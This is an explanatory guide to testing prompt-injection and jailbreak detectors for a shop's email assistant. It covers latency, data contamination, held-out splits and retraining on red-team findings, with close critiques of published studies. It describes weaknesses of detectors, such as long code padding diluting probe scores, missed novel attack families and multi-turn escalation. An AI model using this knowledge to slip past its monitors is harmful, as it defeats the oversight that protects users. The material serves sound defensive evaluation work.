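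NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* recommends giving the grader clear rules, running it several times on the same data, and labelling a sample by hand, especially where its answers differ between runs. Hiding the guard mode from the human labellers removes another source of bias. When a run produces only a few dozen successes, as the shop's blocking run did, someone can read them all. A sample of the failures needs checking too, since the grader may have missed some successes.

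### Latency and cost

NVIDIA's article also measures the delay from each added guardrail. It tested a company chatbot on the same 215 interactions in four configurations.

| Guardrails | Average response time | 95th percentile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83.0% |
| Content moderation and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89.1% |
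| Content moderation, jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.9% |

The article labels the score "policy violations detected", but the chatbot in the first row has no guardrails to detect them, so its 75% must be the share of cases that the main model and its instructions handled correctly. The full set of guardrails raised that share by about 24 percentage points and added roughly half a second of delay. These figures do not show which guardrail helps most, because each row adds a check to the ones before it. Topic control might have added more or less if it had come first.

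The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses arrive, is worth reporting because averages hide slow cases. The team should also time harmless requests separately. In block mode, a flagged message never reaches the main model, so a test set full of attacks can make a guard look faster than it will be for customers.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a careful method for timing detectors, with timing runs separate from the accuracy runs. Each detector processed the same 450 prompts of varying lengths, one at a time, after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. Most ran on similar hardware, but OpenAI's was available only over the internet, so its times are not strictly comparable. Sending one request at a time also leaves out the queues that form when many customers write at once, so the shop would need a separate load test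 to measure those.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detectors and general models used as judges, and reported detection, false alarms, delay and cost separately. On harmful content, the best specialised detectors matched the best general models, with detection rates of 93% to 96%, and specialised detectors typically ran about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, but they were slower, and the closed ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. A shop can first rule out detectors that are too slow or expensive, then compare the rest at the same false positive rate.

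### A recent comparison of two configurations

In September 2026, Red Hat's *evaluating llm guardrail configs locally with evalhub* compared two NeMo Guardrails configurations for catching prompt injections and jailbreaks. One used pattern rules, and the other used a small classifier based on DeBERTa, an open language model. Both ran on the same labelled mix of attacks and harmless prompts from public datasets.

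| | Pattern rules | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Detection rate | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Precision | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Median delay | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Average delay | 14.8 ms | 121.6 ms |
| 95th percentile delay | 20.7 ms | 294 ms |

The classifier caught five times as many attacks and raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage doesn't come from a looser threshold. Red Hat describes it as about three times slower, which is right for the median, but it was about eight times slower on average and about fourteen times slower at the 95th percentile.

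Red Hat calls the rules only marginally better than a coin flip. The published rates imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a guard that blocked everything would have been about 57% accurate, which is more accurate than the rules. The rules' precision of 86.7% looks respectable on its own because more than half of the prompts were attacks.

The test scores whether each guard blocks or allows a prompt, without sending the attacks on to a main model. It can therefore show which detector is better on these prompts, but not how many successful attacks either would prevent. The shop would still need its own unguarded run to measure that. It would also need to recalculate precision for the share of attacks in its own traffic. If one message in 1,000 were an attack and the other rates stayed the same, the classifier's precision would fall from 97.9% to about 3.5%.

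## Keeping training attacks apart from test attacks

A detector's score on a fixture set is weak evidence of how well it will catch new attacks if the detector has learned from those fixtures or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. A team that trains its own detector can prevent it by controlling which fixtures go into training, but a team that downloads one often doesn't know what the developer trained it on, so it has to look for signs of contamination or write new attacks.

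### Why a random split fails

Test data is usually held out by shuffling all the examples and setting some aside, perhaps 20%. This works when the examples are independent, but attack collections contain many variants of the same attack. Suppose the shop's red team writes five versions of one refund email, and a random split gives each version an 80% chance of going into the training set. If one version ends up in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set (1 − 0.2⁴). The detector can then recognise the test version from the shared wording.

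In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, a classifier scored 100% on a random split. About 70% of the test prompts in that split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The same kind of classifier scored 75.5% on a test set with new documents and new attack lines, where most attacks belonged to three types absent from training. It caught only 18.2% of the encoded attacks, one of those three types.

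Adding 24 examples of the two largest missing types to the training data raised the classifier's accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a subset of the test. But all 24 were attacks, and the classifier learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack. On a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

Even after variants are removed, a detector can learn a dataset's formatting, which a random split leaves in both halves. The detector can then do well on the test portion and poorly on other datasets. For example, a detector from the company deepset caught 98.3% of the injections in the test portion of deepset's own public dataset and passed every harmless prompt there, but it flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts in the DeBERTa-v3 paper's dataset.

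### What each split tests

The alternative is to group attacks by template, attack family or some other unit, and to put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The choice of unit determines what the score measures.

| Unit kept on one side | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Prompt, with all its variants | Known techniques applied to new requests |
| Template | New wording of known techniques |
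| Attack family | Techniques absent from training |
| Author | Attacks by people whose style the detector has not seen |
| Dataset | Text from a new source, with its own formatting and topics |
| Date | Attacks that appeared after training |

Splitting by prompt is the least that a team should do. The dataset in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) contains answers from 16 models to the same questions, so a question can appear 16 times or more. All the rows for one question go to the same side. *Gate AI* (2026) also groups near-duplicates, using sequences of five characters. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two texts, their similarity is

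J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

and texts with J of about 0.8 or more stay together. The difference in F1 between random and grouped splits then gives an estimate of how much leakage inflated the score. If the data has no groups, the two splits are equivalent and the comparison reveals nothing.

Splitting attacks by prompt still leaves every technique in both the training and test sets. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of Prompt Guard 2 on new queries, but all the techniques had appeared in training. A shop can use such a test to check whether its detector will recognise known techniques in future emails, but not whether it will recognise new techniques.

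In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of attempts to extract confidential text, using separate tests for new content and new attack templates. One baseline used only the probabilities that the main model assigned to the last 20 tokens of the input. With Llama 4 Scout as the main model and system prompts as the target, its AUC was 0.986 when the system prompts were new but the attack templates were familiar. With new templates, its AUC was 0.557, barely better than guessing. Splitting the data only by system prompt would therefore have made the baseline look excellent. The paper's proposed detector scored 0.947 with new system prompts and 0.974 with new templates, so the new templates were not simply harder to detect.

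Holding out a family can also produce a very high score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 99.98% on four families, each held out in turn, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract a system prompt, so the held-out family may closely resemble the other three. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from one pool, so a detector that had learned to recognise that pool would score well too. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) addresses the second problem by also holding out the harmless sessions that came from the same computers as the held-out attacks.

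Splitting attacks by author requires a record of who wrote each one, such as the anonymous team numbers in LLMail-Inject. Anthropic has split attacks by red-teamer. The shop would train on emails from some members of its red team and test on emails from the others.

Splitting by date comes closest to the conditions of deployment, where new attacks appear after a detector has been trained. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but its miss rate rose to 5.5% over the next nine months. The timeline was partly simulated, because for one source the researchers sampled jailbreaks according to their daily popularity on a website. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 30,552 distinct injections from September 2025 to September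 2026. It dates each one by its earliest appearance, so an old attack reused in August does not count as an August attack.

Before holding out a public dataset, a team should check whether its contents also appear in the training sources. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes an audit of 14 sources. The audit counts the prompts that share a run of 13 words with any other source of the same class, then uses language-model embeddings to find close paraphrases, since matching runs of words alone would miss a thoroughly reworded attack.

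### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the dataset split to 18 public collections containing about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The collections include BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail-Inject and Mosscap, as well as harmless sources such as Enron's email archive. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in evidence that free guardrails miss attacks. The code and datasets are public, so others can check the results.

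The main detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Fomin merged the small Gandalf set into Mosscap, which left 17 datasets, and followed this procedure, called leave-one-dataset-out:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Score every text in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, then calculate one AUC from all the scores together.

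Pooling the scores is necessary because eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, and computing AUC requires both. But the scores come from 17 different probes and may not be on the same scale.

For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the samples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Three other models also had a higher AUC under cross-validation.

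| Model supplying the activations | Cross-validation AUC | Held-out datasets AUC | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9, so one of the published figures is slightly off. More importantly, all four probes looked nearly perfect in cross-validation, including the two that did much worse on new sources.

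Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could measure accuracy on each source both with and without that source in the training data. Leaving the source out lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav, a mixed collection of jailbreaks and injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard, another such collection. For a shop with a support inbox, the Enron result is the most worrying. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on others from the archive, and 17.4% when it had not. The two figures come from different samples of the archive, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

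Detection rates can also vary widely for attacks of the same kind. When the test dataset was held out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Fomin also held out whole categories of attack, which lowered the pooled AUC by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one had helped the probe classify the other. Holding out one dataset therefore understates the problem when a similar dataset stays in the training data.

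Zizzo and colleagues' earlier test shows that when a classifier does worse on unfamiliar datasets, the errors can be mostly false alarms. Their DeBERTa classifier caught 96.3% of attacks from familiar datasets and 91% from new ones, but its precision fell from 97.8% to 53.3%. Part of that fall occurred because attacks made up 16% of the familiar test set and only 3.5% of the new one. The published figures also imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. At the old rate, precision on the new datasets would have been about 89%.

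### Why the gap is hard to close

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing, when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations used for the 0.912 result. A probe can therefore easily detect a text's source, and for the eleven single-class datasets the source determines the label.

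To look for features that act as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight after leaving out dataset i, w₋ᵢ. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio over all the datasets:

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w).

A retention near 1 means that the feature's weight does not depend on any single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, so Fomin counted them as shortcuts. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, with 0.3 giving 14% and 0.7 giving 56%. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

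Seven remedies also failed. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out datasets, which was 81.8% for the original Llama probe.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the network to hide which dataset a text came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, using the square root of size | −0.5 |
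| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions did the most harm. It raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The likely reason is that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so deleting it also damages attack detection. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so a better version might still work. For now, a team that needs a detector to work on its own emails would do better to collect harmless emails from its own inbox than to rely on these corrections.

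### Comparing guards by category of attack

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a judge (Llama 3.1 8B with a short instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe"). This table shows detection rates in percent. Each probe column uses the threshold at which the probe has the same false positive rate as the guard to its left.

| Attack category | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | Judge | Probe at 4.4% |
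|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool results | – | 24.3 | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Extraction of secrets | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |

Each guard mostly catches the kind of attack it was designed for. Llama Guard, whose policy covers harmful content, catches nearly all the harmful requests but few injections. Prompt Guard 2 looks for attempts to override instructions and catches every attempt to extract a secret. The paper's introduction claims that, at equal false positive rates, the probe catches more indirect attacks than all three guards, but by the paper's own figures Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and the probe 20.5%.

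The probe's high scores on tool results should also be read with caution. The tool-result attacks come from InjecAgent, which contains only attacks, and none of the harmless sources consists of tool results. A probe that flagged every tool result would therefore score 100% in that row with no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard could not be run on this test because their input formats have no place for descriptions of an agent's tools.

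The judge's score depended heavily on its instructions. On 10,054 indirect injections and harmless prompts, four versions gave these results.

| Instruction to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the judge to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

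The security analyst version flagged 91.1% of the harmless BIPIA emails, so it would have blocked most of the shop's inbox. Mentioning indirect injection more than doubled detection and reduced false alarms. The comparison by category used the basic instruction, so it understates how well the judge can do. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the best practical version caught 46.0% of the indirect injections and the probe caught 68.2%. The judge was also a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

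### Ten guard models on new prompts

Leave-one-dataset-out works only for detectors that a team can retrain. For a finished guard model, a team can instead write new attacks and compare the results with those on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) did this with ten open guard models. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts, the best score of any model, but on only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. Several other explanations are possible, and the published figures are detailed enough to test some of them.

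The scores measure accuracy over attacks and harmless prompts together, and the public and new sets mix the two in very different proportions. The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. Its breakdown of errors suggests that 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench are listed but were never run. If so, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and 10 of the 145 new ones are harmless. A guard that called everything safe would then score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new set, a gap of almost 32 points caused only by the difference in proportions.

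This effect can be removed by working back from the published percentages to the number of attacks each model classified correctly. The only unknown is how many of the ten new harmless prompts each model got right, so the results are narrow ranges.

| Guard model | Published gap (points) | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
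| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The difference in the mix of attack classes between the two sets explains nearly all of Llama Guard's drop and none of Qwen3Guard's. Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. A small gap between the sets alone therefore doesn't show that a guard works well, because a guard that does equally badly on both has no gap.

With 145 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 33.8% runs from about 26% to 42%. The true interval is probably wider because many of the prompts share a style, but chance cannot plausibly account for a drop of 57 points.

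Young ran five of the models with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, a difference of about 14 of the 1,445 prompts. Even if all 14 were new prompts, the score on the new prompts would change by only ten percentage points. Prompt format mattered far more for ShieldGemma-2B, a small Google guard model, whose accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

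A rule-based program converted each model's answer into a verdict. For Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, Young reports that 49.9% of harmful prompts got the right verdict and 12.5% got through, which leaves more than a third with no usable verdict. In some of these cases, the model answered the request instead of classifying it. Young praises this model for having the smallest gap, but that gap may depend as much on the parser as on the model. Young found that the best models' answers were easy to parse, so parsing failures are a less likely explanation for Qwen3Guard's results. However, the description of the parser doesn't mention Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial". New prompts about borderline subjects could easily have received that label, and the score would then depend on how the program counted it.

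Besides being new, Young's prompts present requests as business or research, whereas the public JailbreakBench prompts mostly ask for harmful things openly. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and acknowledges that they may favour styles expected to succeed. Across all the models, 87.3% of the business-style attacks got through, compared with at most 24.4% in any JailbreakBench category.

Some of the new prompts may not be attacks under a guard's own policy. The examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. A harmful-content guard could reasonably classify both as safe. The two annotators agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.89, but they may have applied a different policy from the guard's.

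Qwen3Guard's failure on these prompts therefore looks real, but the study can't show how much of it is due to contamination and how much to harder or more ambiguous prompts. A better test would use new prompts with harmful requests as open as those in JailbreakBench. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of them, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation for its public score, but if it caught far fewer, contamination would be much more plausible.

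Testers can check more directly when the developer publishes the training data. Liu searched the training data of PIGuard, the detector that caught most injections in BIPIA but very few in AgentDojo, and found 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. PIGuard had therefore been trained on BIPIA's format but not on its test attacks.

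The training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs that carried those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the ones that carried the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that seeing the instructions in training helped. Liu notes that PIGuard did best on benchmarks whose inputs have the same form as its training data. The shop should therefore check a detector's training data for texts that look like the shop's emails, as well as for copies of its fixtures.

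### Changes in length and format

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They made every test set differ from the training data in some way. The training prompts were almost all short, but for the long tests the researchers put requests before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

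| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
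| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. A request of 300 tokens makes up about 0.03% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. The attention probe gives more weight to some tokens than others, but the code still outweighs the request.

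Using only the highest scores solves that problem, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to contain a high-scoring token. The researchers' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a single odd token has less influence. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

The probes still had difficulty generalizing to multi-turn attacks, in which a harmless-looking conversation gradually becomes malicious. The preferred probe missed about a quarter of these attacks. One alternative missed only 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so the probes had few to learn from.

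The researchers also found contamination in their long prompts. Of 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 contained a request that was already in the short training data, so they removed these from the test and kept the other 436. Adding hundreds of thousands of tokens of code had made the prompts look new without changing the attack inside. The shop could create the same problem by pasting old refund attacks from its training set into longer test emails. If it assigns each attack to training or testing before creating the longer versions, it can keep every version in the same set as its original.

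## Feeding red-team findings back into the detector

When the shop's red team finds an attack that the detector misses, the shop can retrain the detector on it. The new version will probably catch that attack, so the shop needs to test it on other attacks to find out whether it has learned anything more general. The shop also has to check that the new version doesn't block more harmless emails or miss attacks that the old one caught.

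### From a finding to a new version

Suppose an email falsely claims that a manager has approved a refund. The detector gives it a low score, and the assistant calls the refund tool. The team first replays the email with a dummy refund tool to confirm the failure, and checks the log to see whether the detector received the whole email. If it didn't, retraining won't help. The team should confirm false alarms in the same way, because harmless messages that the detector blocked are just as useful for retraining.

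Some missed attacks are found in production rather than by the red team. *Lattice* (2026) describes a system that looks for conversations that a general safety classifier flags but the application's own guardrails let through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a retraining loop that the Chinese company Sangfor runs for its guardrail product. The loop measures how far each conversation is from the training data, groups the most distant ones, and sends a group to staff once it contains at least 30 conversations. Staff confirm each new threat before any training starts, partly to make the loop harder to poison. Without that check, an attacker could report hundreds of ordinary refund requests as attacks and teach the detector to block them.

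The team then removes exact duplicates, labels the email and compares it with the stored fixtures. If the email is a close variant of a stored attack, it joins that attack's cluster in the training or test set. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster, and the team assigns the whole cluster to one of the two sets before anyone writes variants. The shop could put the email in training and ask a red-team member who hasn't seen it to write separate test attacks that make the same kind of false claim.

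A language model can write variants for a training cluster, changing the wording, names and amounts. The variants should include harmless messages, such as an email about a refund that a manager actually approved. Otherwise the detector may learn to flag every mention of an approved refund, much as the classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* learned to flag encoded text. Generated labels also need checking. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), by researchers at Apple, treats all generated labels as weak until someone cleans the data, and warns that generated text may lack the noise of real messages.

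Two experiments suggest that retraining works better when the data includes examples the old version handled well, not only those it got wrong. When Ming and colleagues kept only the new gambling examples that the old version misjudged or was unsure about, the retrained detector caught 89.9% of attacks and flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts. Adding back some of the examples that the old version handled well raised detection to 98.9% and lowered the false positive rate to 1.5%. Piet and colleagues found that retraining on only the most uncertain half of their data lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate.

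Retraining changes the detector's scores, so the team must choose a new threshold before replaying the old attacks and the benign set. If the new version passes, the team runs it in detect-only mode while the old version continues to block, and someone reads the messages on which the two disagree. The new version starts blocking only after this review, and the team keeps the old one so that it can switch back.

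A feedback loop can also retrain the main model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for a browser agent. When an automated attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent's model to resist it and uses the attack records to improve other safeguards. If the main model and the detector both change in one release, the team needs to rerun the attacks with the detector off to tell which change stopped an attack.

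### Regression sets and held-out sets

The shop should keep the old attacks in two separate sets, because a high score means something different on each.

| | Regression set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Every confirmed failure available to developers, including those in the training data | Attacks from clusters that nobody has used for training or tuning |
| Meaning of a high score | Known holes are still closed | The detector catches attacks it has not learned |
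| What developers see | Every result | As little as possible |

Suppose the detector misses 12 held-out attacks and the developers read them to work out why. Those attacks have now influenced the design of the next version, so they and the rest of their clusters should move permanently to the regression set.

Published results don't always separate regression results from held-out ones. The system in *Lattice* found eight gaps in its guardrails, generated 24 test attacks from them and made five updates. Its F1 on an ethics dataset then rose from 86% to 93%. The system apparently used the same dataset to find the gaps, so the gain is closer to a regression result than a held-out one.

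A dataset can stop being held-out even if the detector is never retrained. *GuardrailAgent* keeps a store of known attacks and refreshes it from public datasets, for example weekly or monthly. Once a refresh imports a dataset, that dataset is no longer a fair test of the detector.

### A release rule

A team should write its release rule before it sees the new version's scores, or it may be tempted to excuse a failure. The shop's rule might look like this.

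| Fixtures | What the new version must do |
|---|---|
| 200 held-out attacks in each family | Catch at least 90% in every family |
| 5,000 ordinary messages | Flag at most 1% |
| 300 hard benign cases | Flag at most 5% |
| Critical regression cases | Catch all of them |
| Other regression cases | Catch at least 98% |
| 1,000 harmless tasks in block mode | Complete at most ten fewer than with the current version |

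The critical cases are attacks that once triggered a refund or exposed customer data. The shop doesn't release a new version of the detector if it misses any of them, however good its average scores are.

The rule is unreliable when attack families are small. With ten families of 50 attacks each, a detector whose true catch rate is 95% in every family would fail the rule about a third of the time, because a chance run of misses in any one family is enough to fail it. If the true rate in one family were only 85%, the detector would still pass that family's check 22% of the time. With 200 attacks in each family, those chances fall to about 1% and 3%. A team without that many attacks could merge related families.

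Rajesh Khanna Bolloju gave a practitioner's account of such a rule in an October 2026 talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal, Then Building Agents to Beat It*. According to the abstract on SecWest's site, agents continuously generate attacks against the live detector. The team then retrains the detector on verified misses and wrongly blocked prompts, and ships a new version only if recall holds and false positives stay within a budget. The abstract also mentions sorting real findings from false ones when machines produce them in volume. It gives no measurements, so it shows how one team organises the loop but not how well the loop works.

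Sangfor releases a new version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and no more than five points below the previous version's on every earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is under 90, the loop generates new training data. In all other cases, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning.

F1 alone is a loose limit on false alarms. Sangfor's test set for role-play jailbreaks has 1,260 attacks and 643 harmless prompts. A detector that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 132 of the harmless prompts, about a fifth, would still have an F1 of 95. Sangfor's actual detector flagged only 1.7% of them, but the rule didn't require that. Losses within the five-point allowance could also add up, because each version is compared with the previous one. Five releases that each lost four points on an old threat would all pass, leaving the detector 20 points worse on that threat. A fixed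 minimum for each family prevents this.

### Learning from a single example

Research on this loop usually starts from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which studied how much a defence can learn from a few attacks. The study used six jailbreak strategies, including gradual multi-turn conversations and encoded requests. Each strategy had a training set and a test set that used the same variant, and a second test set that used a variant the defence had not seen, such as a different encoding. Each set started from 100 harmful requests that did not appear in the others.

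The defence saw one or more successful attacks per strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 attempts at similar attacks for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, which the researchers call proliferation. They compared five ways of using the results:

- fine-tuning a guard model (Llama Guard 2)
- writing pattern rules
- training a simple classifier on embeddings
- showing the guard model similar attacks as examples
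- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example per strategy, it lowered the average attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar variants and 93.6% on unseen ones. Pattern rules also improved quickly, lowering the rate by more than 93% on familiar variants, but they did much worse on unseen ones.

The generated variants made fine-tuning much more effective. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average over both test sets. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated examples to keep the amount of training data equal, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though not steadily.

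The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. But the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard had probably adapted to that source. The shop would need to repeat the check on its own emails.

The unseen variants in this study still belong to strategies that the guard has trained on, so the 93.6% figure does not measure performance against wholly new attack families. The attackers also did not revise their attacks after the guard changed. The method depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm. A shop with a $50 limit on unapproved refunds can probably accept one failure and learn from it, but a service that could reveal dangerous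 weapons information may not be able to.

### Forgetting older attacks

Some systems update the detector on each new attack instead of retraining it on everything, which is faster but may make it worse on prompts it used to classify correctly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *AdaptiveGuard* with a small detector based on GPT-2. A second check measures how much each prompt differs from the detector's training data, and the detector updates itself on prompts whose difference exceeds a limit.

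For each of ten jailbreak families, the researchers started with a fresh copy of the detector and, after each update, measured detection on 50 held-out attacks from that family. The detector reached its best rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the slowest family took 38. The experiment used only the 992 of 1,050 attacks that the novelty check had already caught.

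To test for forgetting, Yang and colleagues measured F1 on 954 ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. It stayed at about 85% when they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), but was 80% when they updated the whole model. The fully updated model may have learned to flag everything. It caught 100% of the jailbreaks, as would a detector that called every prompt unsafe. If the score treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, that detector would have an F1 of 80.3%, because 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe. The model's false positive rate would show whether it flags everything.

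In another test, one detector learned all ten families in sequence and caught every held-out attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that it retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But they tested each family just after the detector had learned it, so the result doesn't show whether the detector could still catch the first family after learning the tenth.

Sangfor's results do include that check. This table gives F1 scores for six threats, which the company added one at a time.

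| Threat, in order of addition | Before its round | After its round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

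The detector's score on a threat never fell by more than 0.6 points after the round that targeted it. Sangfor starts each round from the untrained base model and trains it on the data it has kept from every round, so the older attacks are always in the training data. This is practical because the detector has only 1.7 billion parameters. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process.

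The scores in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because Sangfor appears to use the same test sets to decide on releases. A better test is three sets of attacks that the researchers took or reproduced from published work and did not train on. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so the published F1 scores convert directly to detection rates. The gains are large, though smaller than the table might suggest. Detection rose from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role-play and from 56% to 86% for mathematical or logical notation.

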